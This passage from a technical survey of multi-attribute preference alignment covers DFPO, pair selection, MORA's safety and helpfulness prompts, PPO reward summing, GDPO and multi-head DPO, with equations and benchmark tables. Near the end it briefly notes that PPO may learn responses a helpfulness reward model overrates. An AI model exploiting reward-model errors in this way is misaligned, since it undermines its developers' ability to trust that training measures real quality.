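If the labels for a pair split evenly, the policy does best by keeping its original preference between the two responses. If three labels favor A and one favors B, the policy should prefer A a little more than before when $\beta$ is 2, but a $\beta$ of 0.1 would multiply the odds of A over B by 59,049. These values are for a pair considered in isolation. In practice, all pairs share the same model weights and training usually stops after one or a few passes, so real margins will differ.

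The formula counts labels regardless of how large each difference is. In the headache example, question A won two attributes and B won one, so the best margin is 0.69 in A's favour. A won its two attributes by three points each and lost neutral wording by four. If the developer doubles the weight of the neutrality set, the labels split evenly and the best margin falls to zero, even though B then has the higher weighted total score.

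On such a pair, attribute labels have no advantage over overall labels. If four judges gave overall verdicts and split three to one, the best margin would also be 1.10, so training would push the policy toward the same margin whether the disagreement was between attributes or between people.

ALFA never labels the same pair on two attributes, so its conflicts occur between pairs. For example, a rewrite for medical accuracy might introduce a technical term, while a rewrite for clarity removes one. Some labels then favor technical wording and others count against it. Where the policy can't distinguish these cases from the context, it learns a compromise between them.

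### A loss that includes the other attributes

Many attribute datasets have only one label per pair, because labelling each pair on every attribute costs more. Ordinary DPO then pushes the margin without limit towards the response preferred on that one attribute, even if the other response is better on every other attribute. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026), a revised version of *Beyond Single*, derives a loss that takes the other attributes into account.

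They begin with the usual KL-penalised objective but use the average of $K$ attribute rewards:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_j(x,y)\Big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

Rearranging the solution, as in the derivation of DPO, gives the sum of the rewards:

$$\sum_{j} r_j(x,y) = K\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + K\beta\log Z(x)$$

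A pair labelled for attribute $k$ gives information about $r_k$ alone, so they move the other rewards to the right-hand side:

$$r_k(x,y) = K\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + K\beta\log Z(x) - \sum_{j\neq k} r_j(x,y)$$

The last step is to put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. The $Z(x)$ terms cancel as before. Writing $m$ for the ordinary DPO margin and $g_j = r_j(x,y_w) - r_j(x,y_l)$ for the reward gap on attribute $j$, the loss is

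$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(K m - \sum_{j\neq k} g_j\Big)\Big]$$

Zhang and colleagues call this direct fine-grained preference optimisation (DFPO). The new term, $-\sum_{j\neq k} g_j$, is the preference divergence. It is positive when the other attributes on balance favour the rejected response and negative when they favour the preferred one.

At the start of training, when the margin is zero, the gradient weight of a pair with four attributes, labelled for neutrality, depends on the other three attributes. If each opposes the label by 1, the preference divergence is +3 and the weight is $\sigma(-3) = 0.05$. If each supports the label by 1, the divergence is −3 and the weight is $\sigma(3) = 0.95$. Ordinary DPO would give the pair a weight of 0.50 in both cases.

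The margin now represents the average over all four attributes, so a margin of zero means that the policy treats the two responses as equal overall. If the other three attributes favour the rejected response by 3 in total, neutrality must favour the preferred response by 3 to make up the difference. The policy then already predicts the observed label with a probability of 0.95 and has little to learn from it. When the other attributes support the label, a zero margin makes the label very unlikely, and the policy needs a large correction.

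The weights change as the margin grows:

| Margin | Ordinary DPO | Other three oppose | Two support, one opposes | Other three support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 1.0 | 0.27 | less than 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

The loss also multiplies every gradient by $K$, which doesn't affect the balance between pairs.

Unlike pooling, this loss accounts for the size of each difference. If the labels for each attribute follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward gaps are correct, the best margin on a pair is the average gap across all attributes. If the scores in the headache example served as rewards, the gaps would be 3, 3, 0 and −4, averaging 0.5 in favour of A. Counting neutrality twice would change the average to −0.4 and favour B, whereas pooling gave zero. Zhang and colleagues use equal weights throughout. They leave for future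 work both weighted rewards and an objective that maximises the reward on the worst attribute.

The disadvantage is that DFPO's loss requires a reward gap for every unlabelled attribute, so DFPO needs the reward models that DPO eliminated.

### Keeping only the pairs that agree

Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a simpler way to use preference divergence. They estimate it for every pair in advance, keep the pairs with the most negative values (30% in their main experiment), and run ordinary DPO on those.

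To estimate the gaps, Zhang and colleagues fine-tune Llama 3.2 3B on 30% of the preference data as a single reward model for all the attributes, with a different system prompt for each. The model then scores every pair on the attributes for which the pair has no label. The raw gaps are hard to compare between attributes, so they divide each gap by a value near the top of its attribute's range and cut off anything beyond −1 or 1. With four attributes, the divergence therefore lies between −3 and 3, and the two pairs in the example above are the extreme cases.

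They also correct for length by training the reward model on a more even mix of pairs won by the longer and the shorter response, and by adding a penalty that discourages it from rewarding length. Without the penalty, the win-rate of a Qwen2.5 7B model trained on the selected pairs fell from 13.8% to 11.7%, which was still above the 9.3% from using all the pairs.

Zhang and colleagues support the selection rule with a proof that keeping the pairs with the most negative divergence minimises both an upper and a lower bound on the DFPO loss. The proof assumes that the rewards are bounded and that training reaches the same margins whichever pairs it uses. Minimising the bounds also doesn't guarantee the lowest loss or the best responses, so the main evidence for the method is its experimental results.

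### Results at three levels of conflict

The main experiment used UltraFeedback. For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues paired the response that had the highest average score with another chosen at random, which gave 63,452 pairs. They labelled each pair using just one of UltraFeedback's four attributes. They varied how often each attribute supplied the label to make three versions of the dataset, in which 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels conflicted with the overall preference.

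The policy was Llama 3.1 8B, which they first fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained it with DPO for one pass and compared several ways of using the data:

- *pooled:* every pair, with its single attribute label
- *overall score:* every pair, relabelled using the dataset's overall score
- *mean score:* every pair, relabelled using the average of its four attribute scores
- *DFPO:* every pair, with the new loss
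- *selected:* ordinary DPO on the 30% of pairs with the most agreement

Two controls also kept 30% of the pairs. The first kept a random sample. The second used a single reward model, trained on the pooled labels without separating the attributes, and kept the pairs whose labels best matched the model's predictions.

The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a public benchmark in which GPT-4o compares each response with one from GPT-4. It also gives a pairwise score, for which Qwen2-Max compared each model with the one trained on overall scores, using 1,030 prompts from five test sets. A score of 1.00 means equal wins and losses, and 1.20 means that wins exceeded losses by 20% of the prompts.

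| Training | AlpacaEval 2, 10% conflict | AlpacaEval 2, 30% conflict | Pairwise, 10% | Pairwise, 20% | Pairwise, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 14.0% | 14.0% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Overall score | 20.0% | 20.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean score | 22.2% | 22.2% | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Pooled | 21.1% | 16.4% | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| DFPO | 24.7% | 21.0% | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| Random 30% | 19.6% | 18.8% | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
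| Single reward model, 30% | 23.3% | 21.8% | 1.18 | 1.19 | 1.17 |
| Selected 30% | 26.1% | 24.7% | 1.24 | 1.23 | 1.21 |

The first three rows are the same at every level because they don't use the single attribute labels.

Conflicting labels harm pooled training. At the 10% level, pooling did slightly better than training on the overall score, but at the 30% level it did worse on both measures. It also did worse than training on a random 30% of the same pairs, by 16.4% to 18.8% on AlpacaEval 2, so more data made the model worse when enough of the labels conflicted.

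Pooling never beat the mean score, which averages the attributes into a single label before training. If a developer has scores on every attribute for every response, these results favour averaging them first. Pooling makes more sense when each pair has only one attribute label, since averaging isn't possible then. Pooling's small lead over the overall score at the 10% level may partly reflect the scoring errors that Argilla found. The lead is about one point on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 prompts, so it could also be due to chance.

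DFPO improved on pooling at all three levels of conflict, but its results still fell as conflict increased. Training on the selected subset gave much more stable results. Zhang and colleagues suggest that mistakes in the estimated gaps directly affect every DFPO update, whereas selection uses the estimates only to rank the pairs. Scoring the pairs and training on the subset took 18.6 GPU hours, compared with 33.6 for ordinary DPO on all the pairs and 42.1 for DFPO.

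Much of the benefit of selecting pairs didn't depend on separate attributes. At the 10% level, choosing pairs with a single reward model raised the AlpacaEval 2 result by 3.8 points over a random choice, and measuring agreement between attributes added another 2.8. At the 30% level, each step added roughly 2.9 points.

For the Llama model, using UltraFeedback's real scores for all four attributes instead of the estimated gaps gave similar results, with 25.4% at the low conflict level and 25.0% at the high one. For Qwen2.5 7B, the estimates did considerably better, at 22.2% compared with 17.0% for the real scores. Zhang and colleagues attribute this advantage to the real scores being imprecise, because they have only a few possible values. The explicit length correction may also have helped, since the measure itself adjusts for length.

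The Qwen results are otherwise mixed. Pooling scored higher than training on the overall score in the pairwise comparison (1.15 to 1.00) but lower on AlpacaEval 2 (15.6% to 16.5%). On HelpSteer, a smaller dataset of 18,010 pairs with five attributes, the two methods were level for Llama at just under 10%, and keeping only the half of the pairs with the most agreement raised this to 12.1%. Two of HelpSteer's attributes are complexity and verbosity, and more of either isn't obviously better.

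On the 10% conflict data, selecting anywhere from 30% to 50% of the pairs gave similar pairwise scores, between 1.22 and 1.24, while selecting 20% gave 1.15. With 40% and 50%, a version without the length correction scored slightly higher, at 1.26 and 1.27. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the pairwise judge favours longer answers, and the version with the correction stayed ahead on the length-adjusted measure. The reported spreads in the pairwise scores reflect variation between the five test sets, so they don't measure how much the results would change if the training were repeated.

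As a check, they also trained on the 20% of pairs with the least agreement. The pairwise score was 0.54, worse than the 0.64 of the model before DPO. This confirms that the estimates identify something real, but it isn't surprising, because the label in those pairs favours a response that rates worse on the other attributes, and the judge assesses helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail together.

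The study's tests all measured overall quality, and none measured honesty or truthfulness separately, so the study doesn't show whether the selected subset taught each attribute well. Zhang and colleagues also assume that conflicts come "primarily from data quality issues" rather than real trade-offs. If an attribute often conflicts with the others for good reason, selection will remove many of the pairs that could have taught it. The neutrality label in the headache example would be among the first removed, even though it is correct and useful.

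Selecting the pairs with the most negative preference divergence could also work against the purpose of a dataset like ALFA's. A perfect ALFA rewrite changes one attribute and leaves the other five alone, so its divergence would be close to zero. The most negative values would come from rewrites that improved several attributes at once, where the attribute label matches the overall one. Keeping only these pairs would discard the cleanest examples of each attribute. A safer rule for such data might be to remove only the pairs with a clearly positive divergence, where improving one attribute damaged others. This rule is untested, but it would also catch some of the side effects that ALFA's filter misses.

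A test on a commercial system is closer to ALFA because each pair had only one label. Zhang and colleagues collected 30,000 pairs of sales scripts for Taobao Live, a livestream shopping service, and a Qwen model labelled each pair for truthfulness, relevance, expressiveness or linguistic style. Compared with the model before DPO, training on all the pairs scored 1.33, training on the 30% with the most agreement scored 1.43, and training on the best half scored 1.53. A random half scored 1.32, about the same as all the pairs. The test did not compare these results with training on overall labels.

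### Changing the prompts

Removing conflicted pairs works only if enough other pairs remain. Safety and helpfulness are harder to reconcile because the safe response to a harmful request is often a refusal, which is rarely helpful. Huang and colleagues demonstrated this conflict with a Llama 3 model that, before preference tuning, gave harmless responses to 46.7% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. DPO on safety pairs alone raised this to 90.4% but lowered the model's helpfulness win rate from 50.0% to 35.9%. DPO on helpfulness pairs alone raised the win rate to 68.3% but lowered the share of harmless responses to 30.0%.

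They argue that the prompts are the cause. When they sampled the model's responses to prompts from a safety dataset, over 30% received the lowest helpfulness score, 1 out of 5. Sampling 64 responses per prompt instead of 16 didn't improve the range of scores. If no response to a prompt can be both safe and helpful, no choice of pairs from that prompt can teach the model to be both.

Their method, Multi-Objective Reward Assimilation (MORA), creates new prompts on which this is possible:

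1. Find prompts on which the model's responses have low average helpfulness.
2. Have a language model combine each one with a different query, producing several new prompts. For instance, a request for help breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi might become part of a question about securing a home network.
3. Sample several responses to each new prompt and score them for safety and helpfulness.
4. Keep the new prompt with the largest helpfulness gap between its best safe response and its worst unsafe one.
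5. Use those two responses as a preference pair for ordinary DPO.

The preferred response is safe and as helpful as possible, while the rejected one is unsafe and as unhelpful as possible. Like Zhang and colleagues' selection, this method gives DPO pairs on which the attributes agree, but it creates the pairs instead of searching for them.

Huang and colleagues used 5,856 of these pairs instead of the original safety data. The table shows results for the Llama 3 model trained on safety and helpfulness data together. MODPO and MO-ODPO are variants of DPO that add terms to balance several objectives, and RSDPO-W chooses pairs from newly sampled responses.

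| Training | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win-rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Pooled DPO | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| MODPO | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| RSDPO-W | 94.0% | 70.1% |
| MO-ODPO | 95.0% | 69.1% |
| MORA | 96.5% | 79.1% |

Pooling improved helpfulness but had little effect on safety. MORA improved both. The other methods that reached at least 94% harmless responses scored slightly lower on helpfulness than pooling.

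The comparison with pooling doesn't isolate the effect of the new prompts, because the baselines used existing responses and MORA used new ones that had passed a safety check. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues kept the original prompts but built pairs from 16 new responses to each. When the helpfulness data came from HelpSteer2, 99.5% of the model's responses were harmless and its helpfulness win-rate was 54.4%. New responses alone can therefore account for the gain in safety. The gain in helpfulness is better evidence that rewriting prompts helps, though the difference in datasets prevents a direct comparison.

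They also trained models on helpfulness, safety and truthfulness in sequence. The strongest competitor was OrthAlign, another method published at ICLR 2026, which restricts the updates for different objectives to separate directions in the model's weights so that they interfere less. With UltraFeedback data and the Llama model, the results were:

| Training in sequence | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win-rate | TruthfulQA score |
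|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 52.7% | 70.9% | 67.0% |
| OrthAlign | 87.3% | 71.6% | 66.6% |
| MORA | 99.7% | 76.6% | 72.5% |

MORA's advantage was less consistent with HelpSteer2 data. With Llama, ordinary DPO had a higher helpfulness win-rate than MORA (72.9% to 72.5%), and with Mistral 7B the two methods had the same truthfulness score. MORA was still far ahead on safety with both models.

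Whether rewriting prompts would help with attributes like ALFA's depends on where the conflict comes from. In the headache example, it comes from the candidate questions, not the prompt. "Did the pain come on within seconds or build up over hours?" is as relevant as question A and doesn't suggest that the cause is stress. Adding it to the dataset as the preferred response would resolve the conflict without changing what the patient wrote.

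## Training with PPO on several attribute rewards

Pooling the pairs for DPO discards the attribute names before training starts. PPO can keep the attributes separate for longer because it learns from scores, and several reward models can score the same response. Reward summing adds those scores into one number, which replaces the single reward in ordinary PPO. Every response the policy generates gets a score on every attribute, even if each original pair was labeled for only one.

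### The procedure

1. Train one reward model on each attribute's preference pairs.
2. Have each reward model score a sample of responses, and record the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $s_k$ of its scores.
3. Choose a weight $w_k$ for each attribute.
4. Let the policy write a response, score it with every reward model, rescale the scores, and add them using the weights.
5. Subtract the KL penalty, update the policy and the value model as in ordinary PPO, and return to step 4.

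For a whole response, the reward after the penalty is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\frac{r_k(x,y)-\mu_k}{s_k}\;-\;\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

PPO still trains the policy on a single total, the weighted sum of the attribute rewards. If a change in wording adds one weighted point of relevance and removes one of neutrality, the total stays the same, so the reward doesn't push the policy toward either version. Unlike with a coarse label, the developer sets the weights explicitly and can track each attribute's score during training.

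### Rewards for sentences and for whole responses

The reward models can score different amounts of text. In Wu and colleagues' question-answering experiment, the relevance model scored each part of a sentence and the factuality model scored each sentence. Both gave +1 for no error and −1 for an error. The completeness model scored the whole answer. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

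PPO can use such scores because it assigns a reward to every token. Wu and colleagues put each score on the last token of the text it refers to:

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t=T_{k,j})\,w_k\,R_k(x,y,j)\;-\;\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $L_k$ is the number of segments that reward model $k$ scores, $R_k(x,y,j)$ is its score for segment $j$, and $T_{k,j}$ is the position of that segment's last token. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at that position and 0 everywhere else.

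Their example is a two-sentence answer to whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The first sentence is wrong and the second is right.

| Claim in the sentence | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water takes longer to boil at altitude | +0.3 | −0.5 | | −0.2 |
| Water boils at a lower temperature there | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +1.1 |

In the paper's illustration, an overall reward model would give the whole answer a single score of −0.35 at the end. With separate rewards, the penalty for the factual error comes at the end of the first sentence, so it doesn't count against the correct sentence that follows.

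Another experiment by Wu and colleagues isolates the effect of placing rewards earlier. They trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using a toxicity detector as the only reward. One version received a single reward at the end. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to how much the sentence lowered the toxicity score. These sentence rewards add up to the same total as the single reward, apart from a constant. The average toxicity of the worst of four samples was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with the sentence rewards. Part of the benefit of a fine-grained reward can therefore come from its position in the text, even with only one attribute.

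Scoring segments also makes the weights harder to interpret. An answer with three sentences, each in two parts, can get up to 1.8 for relevance (6 parts × 0.3) but only 1.5 for factuality (3 sentences × 0.5), although factuality has the larger weight. Many segments also received a reward with the wrong sign, since the relevance model classified 69.6% of segments correctly on development data and the factuality model 77.8%.

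### Why the scores need a common scale

Reward models trained on different attributes can produce very different ranges of scores, even with the same loss. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a larger gap between two scores means the judge's choice is more predictable. If judges pick the same response 95% of the time on one attribute and 70% of the time on another, well-fitted reward models will separate typical pairs by about 2.9 and 0.8 points. Without rescaling, the first attribute has more than three times as much influence because its labels are more consistent, even if it is no more important.

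Of the two questions for the headache patient, A is relevant but leading and B is neutral but vague. Suppose both reward models have a mean score of 0, but the standard deviation is 4 for relevance and 0.5 for neutral wording.

| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance score | +4.0 | −1.0 |
| Neutrality score | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Raw total | 3.4 | −0.4 |
| Normalised total, equal weights | −0.20 | 0.95 |
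| Normalised total, relevance counted twice | 0.80 | 0.70 |

In the raw total, relevance almost entirely determines the result. It would account for 98% of the variance if the two attributes were independent. Dividing each score by its standard deviation gives the attributes equal influence, and B now scores higher. B may not be the better question, because it is vague, but the developer can now correct the result by adjusting the weights. Counting relevance twice puts A narrowly ahead. *Decomposer* (2026), a study of models that convert music into programs, also warns that high-variance rewards can dominate the sum regardless of the weights the developer intended.

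Ivison and colleagues didn't normalise their rewards and found PPO robust to differences in scale. But each run used only one reward model, so changing the scale altered only the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. With several reward models, it also alters the balance between attributes. Normalising the total afterwards doesn't help, because it scales every attribute's reward by the same factor.

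Normalisation also affects how far the policy moves from the reference model. The sum of six normalised rewards, each with a weight of 1, has a standard deviation of about 2.4 if the rewards are independent and 6 if they are perfectly correlated. Adding attributes therefore weakens the KL penalty relative to the total reward, unless the developer reduces the weights or raises $\beta$.

### Normalising within each group of responses

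Much recent work with several rewards replaces PPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a related algorithm that has no value model. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and calculates the advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from each response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The usual practice is to add the rewards first and normalise the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this loses information about how much better one response is than another. Suppose there are two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one response fails both tests and the other passes one, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the other response passes both, the advantages are the same, although the difference in quality is larger.

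Their method, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group before adding:

$$A^{(i)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\frac{r_k^{(i)}-\mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

Here $i$ is one response in the group. Passing both tests now gives advantages of −1.41 and +1.41, while passing one still gives −0.71 and +0.71. A final step normalises the totals across the whole batch so they don't grow with the number of rewards.

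Liu and colleagues tested this on tool calling, in which a model must call the right external function with the right inputs. One reward scored the correctness of the call from −3 to 3, and the other was 0 or 1 depending on whether the output had the required format. The table gives averages over five training runs of a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
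|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO on the total | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

With the 3-billion-parameter version, GDPO's advantage over GRPO was smaller, at 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 for format. The third row shows that a model can learn one reward and completely miss another. The wider range of the correctness reward can't fully explain that failure, because ordinary GRPO summed the same two raw rewards and learned the format.

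GDPO doesn't distinguish every case that GRPO treats as a tie. If two responses pass only the first test and a third passes only the second, every total is 1, so GRPO gives no signal. Liu and colleagues cite this as a difference that GDPO preserves, but with equal weights the two normalised rewards are opposites and add up to zero, so GDPO gives no signal either. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves more generally that normalising the total discards differences between responses with the same weighted sum, whereas normalising each reward first usually keeps them.

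Keeping those differences is useful only if they matter. If the weights express exactly what the developer wants, two responses with the same total are equally good and should receive the same advantage. GDPO effectively changes the weights from prompt to prompt, because it divides by a different standard deviation for each group. With a learned reward model, this can amplify noise. If all the responses to a prompt score between 0.50 and 0.52 for neutrality, dividing by the group's tiny standard deviation turns differences that may be noise into large advantages. Liu and colleagues used rewards that a program could check, so their experiments don't test this risk. Using a standard deviation measured over many prompts, as in the procedure above, avoids the problem.

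Even after normalisation, weights don't always have the intended effect. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with separate rewards for correctness and length. The length reward was much easier to earn. Reducing its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a competition test by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit.

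Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on the competition test rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. A similar rule for medical questions could reward clarity only when the question is medically accurate, so that simple wording can't make up for medical errors.

### The cost of several reward models

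Reward summing with ALFA's six attributes would raise the number of models PPO needs from four to nine. At two bytes per weight, an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes up 16 GB, so six would take up 96 GB, not counting the other three models.

Li and colleagues left reward summing out of ALFA because it requires loading all the reward models during PPO, and because earlier work led them to expect no substantial improvement. All the PPO methods they tested, including reward fusion, need only one reward model in memory at a time. ALFA's results don't show how well reward summing would have worked.

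Using several reward models mainly increases memory use. Wu and colleagues found that training with three small reward models took only about 1% longer than with one overall reward model, although they list the extra computation and memory as a limitation. Scoring a finished response takes one pass through a reward model, whereas generating it takes one pass through the policy for each token. This fits with Ivison and colleagues' finding that generation took up nearly all their training time.

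Using one reward model for all attributes would reduce the memory needed. Zhang and colleagues used such a model to select pairs for DPO, with a different system prompt for each attribute. In PPO, it would need one pass per attribute but only one set of weights. However, errors on different attributes may become more alike, because the same network produces all the scores.

### DPO and PPO on the same data

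PPO takes more compute than DPO even with one reward model, so it is only worthwhile if it produces a better policy. In 2024, Ivison and colleagues compared the two using Tülu 2, an instruction-tuned model with 13 billion parameters, and 60,908 pairs from UltraFeedback. The model's average score across six benchmark categories was 56.8 before preference tuning, 61.0 after DPO and 62.2 after PPO. PPO took three days, plus about ten hours to train the reward model, compared with nine hours for DPO.

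The labels came from the average of UltraFeedback's attribute scores, and PPO used one reward model trained on those labels. The comparison is therefore between algorithms and doesn't test summing rewards. The 1.2-point difference is also fairly small. Ivison and colleagues report another result for the same PPO set-up, 61.7, which is half a point lower.

Across five datasets, PPO scored an average of 0.7 points higher than DPO, a statistically significant difference. It did better on coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but worse on truthfulness (by 2.5). A developer who cared most about truthful answers would have reason to choose DPO.

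Xu and colleagues, also in 2024, found a larger advantage for PPO on dialogue, safety and programming. They attributed much of DPO's difficulty to the gap between the responses in the preference pairs and those the model would write itself. On a safety dataset, DPO produced safe responses 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe responses from that dataset before DPO raised this to 71.8%. They also had the model write new responses, labeled them with a reward model, and ran DPO again. After two rounds, 99.7% of responses were safe, about the same as with PPO, but they were much less helpful than PPO's.

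PPO needs careful tuning. Xu and colleagues' fine-tuned model solved 38.6% of introductory programming problems before reinforcement learning and only 18.0% after basic PPO. Normalising the advantages brought this back to 38.1%, and larger batches raised it to 42.3%. A poor result from PPO may therefore be due to the settings rather than the algorithm.

Later experiments with separate attributes don't show a general advantage for PPO. In ALFA, PPO on the pooled pairs had a far higher win rate than DPO but no better diagnostic accuracy. In the clearest test of reward summing, this method improved one attribute but worsened two others.

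### One output head per attribute

That test comes from Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on UltraFeedback pairs for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. For each attribute, they paired the responses with the highest and lowest scores and left out ties, which gave between 50,800 and 59,200 pairs. Their PPO baseline normalised three rewards and added them with equal weights.

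Shen and colleagues compared this with a form of DPO that gives each attribute its own output head. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state, and the head is the final layer, which turns the hidden state into a score for every possible next token. They made one copy of the head per attribute, with small random changes, and the copies shared the rest of the network.

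During training, a helpfulness pair passes through only the shared network and the helpfulness head. The ordinary DPO loss, calculated from that head's probabilities, updates both and leaves the other heads unchanged. Honesty pairs train the shared network and the honesty head in the same way. Conflicting labels for different attributes can therefore push the shared network's weights in different directions, but each head is trained on only one attribute's labels.

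When the model writes a response, the user can select one head or combine several by averaging their token scores:

$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{H} w_i\,z_i\Big)$$

$H$ is the number of heads, $z_i$ is the list of token scores from head $i$, the weights $w_i$ add up to one, and softmax turns the combined scores into probabilities. Suppose only two next words are possible, "is" and "may". If the helpfulness head gives "is" a probability of 0.80 and the honesty head gives it 0.30, equal weights give "is" a combined probability of 0.57. Changing these weights requires no further training, whereas changing the weights in a reward sum means running PPO again. With two heads, the model was about 13% slower than an ordinary one and used 7% more memory.

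The table shows average scores from trained reward models over three runs. Higher scores are better. MODPO is the DPO variant from the earlier safety comparison.

| Training | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.189 |
| Pooled DPO, one head | 0.604 | 0.306 | 0.201 |
| MODPO, one head | 0.618 | 0.348 | 0.233 |
| PPO on the summed reward | 0.676 | 0.292 | 0.146 |
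| DPO with three heads, averaged | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.248 |

PPO achieved the highest helpfulness but lowered honesty and truthfulness below their starting values. The model with three heads improved all three attributes. Shen and colleagues conclude that keeping the attributes separate gives a better balance than optimising a single sum.

A sum does allow this kind of exchange, since a large enough gain in helpfulness can offset losses elsewhere. In one of the paper's examples, a question about what Real Madrid's president thinks of Ronaldo's contract, speculating beyond the source makes the answer seem more helpful but less honest. But the exchange can't easily explain the whole result, because the three scores in the table add up to only 1.11 for PPO, compared with 1.26 for the model with three heads. The normalised rewards used in training may have given helpfulness more influence than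 these scores do, or PPO may have been poorly tuned. It may also have found responses that the helpfulness reward model overrated, which is a greater risk for PPO because it keeps generating new responses and reinforcing those that score well.

The comparison with PPO changes both the algorithm and the treatment of the attributes, so pooled DPO is a better control for testing the effect of separate heads. The three-head model scored well above pooled DPO on every attribute. This advantage became much larger when Shen and colleagues trained only on 7,500 pairs for which helpfulness and honesty favoured different responses. Pooled DPO reduced helpfulness to 0.340 and honesty to 0.073, while the average of a helpfulness head and an honesty head scored 0.612 and 0.353.

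However, the heads specialised very little. On the full data, the helpfulness head scored 0.631 for helpfulness, and the other two each scored 0.626. The truthfulness head scored slightly lower for truthfulness than the honesty head did. Averaging all three heads beat every individual head on every attribute, so some of the improvement may come from combining several similar predictors. MODPO, with only one head, also scored about the same as the individual heads for honesty and truthfulness. Separate heads are one way to prevent attributes from interfering with each other, but a single head can provide much of the same benefit if the loss takes the other attributes into account.

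## Merging separately trained models, and choosing where to combine

Data mixing combines the attributes before training, and reward summing combines them during PPO. A developer can also train a separate model for each attribute and then average the models' parameters. Policy fusion averages the policies themselves, while reward fusion averages the reward models and then uses the averaged reward model to train a single policy with PPO.

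### How to merge the models

Policy fusion has four steps:

1. Copy the starting model once for each attribute.
2. Train each copy on one attribute's pairs, using DPO or PPO, with the original model as the reference.
3. Choose attribute weights $w_k$ that add up to one. For six equally important attributes, each weight is 1/6.
4. Average the trained copies, parameter by parameter.

$$\theta_{\mathrm{fused}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\theta_k = \theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\delta_k, \qquad \delta_k = \theta_k-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

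Here $\theta_k$ denotes the parameters of the policy for attribute $k$, and $\delta_k$ is the change that training made to them. If a parameter starts at 0.40 and ends at 0.46 in the clarity policy and 0.42 in the focus policy, averaging the two policies equally sets it to 0.44.

The fused policy is an ordinary model of the original size, so it runs no slower. With DPO, training takes about as much compute as it does with pooled data, because each pair still goes through training once. The copies can also train in parallel. PPO takes more compute, since ALFA's six attributes need six reward models and six PPO runs.

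Reward fusion applies the same average to the attribute reward models. PPO then needs only its usual four models in memory, however many attributes there are. If the reward models have changed little from their shared start, the fused model's score is close to the average of their separate scores. Reward fusion therefore has the same scale problem as reward summing. A rough correction is to divide each attribute's weight by the standard deviation of its scores, then rescale the weights to sum to one.

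Both methods require models with the same architecture and starting parameters. When networks start from different random values, parameters in the same position can have unrelated functions, so their average is usually meaningless.

### Why averaging can work

*Rewarded soups* (2023) proposes averaging the parameters of policies trained on different rewards. A network's output depends on its parameters in a complicated way, so an average of two good models could easily be a bad one. The method relies on an empirical finding called linear mode connectivity. If two models were fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model, weighted averages of their parameters usually perform well too. The paper reports that this held for language models, image captioning, image generation and simulated locomotion.

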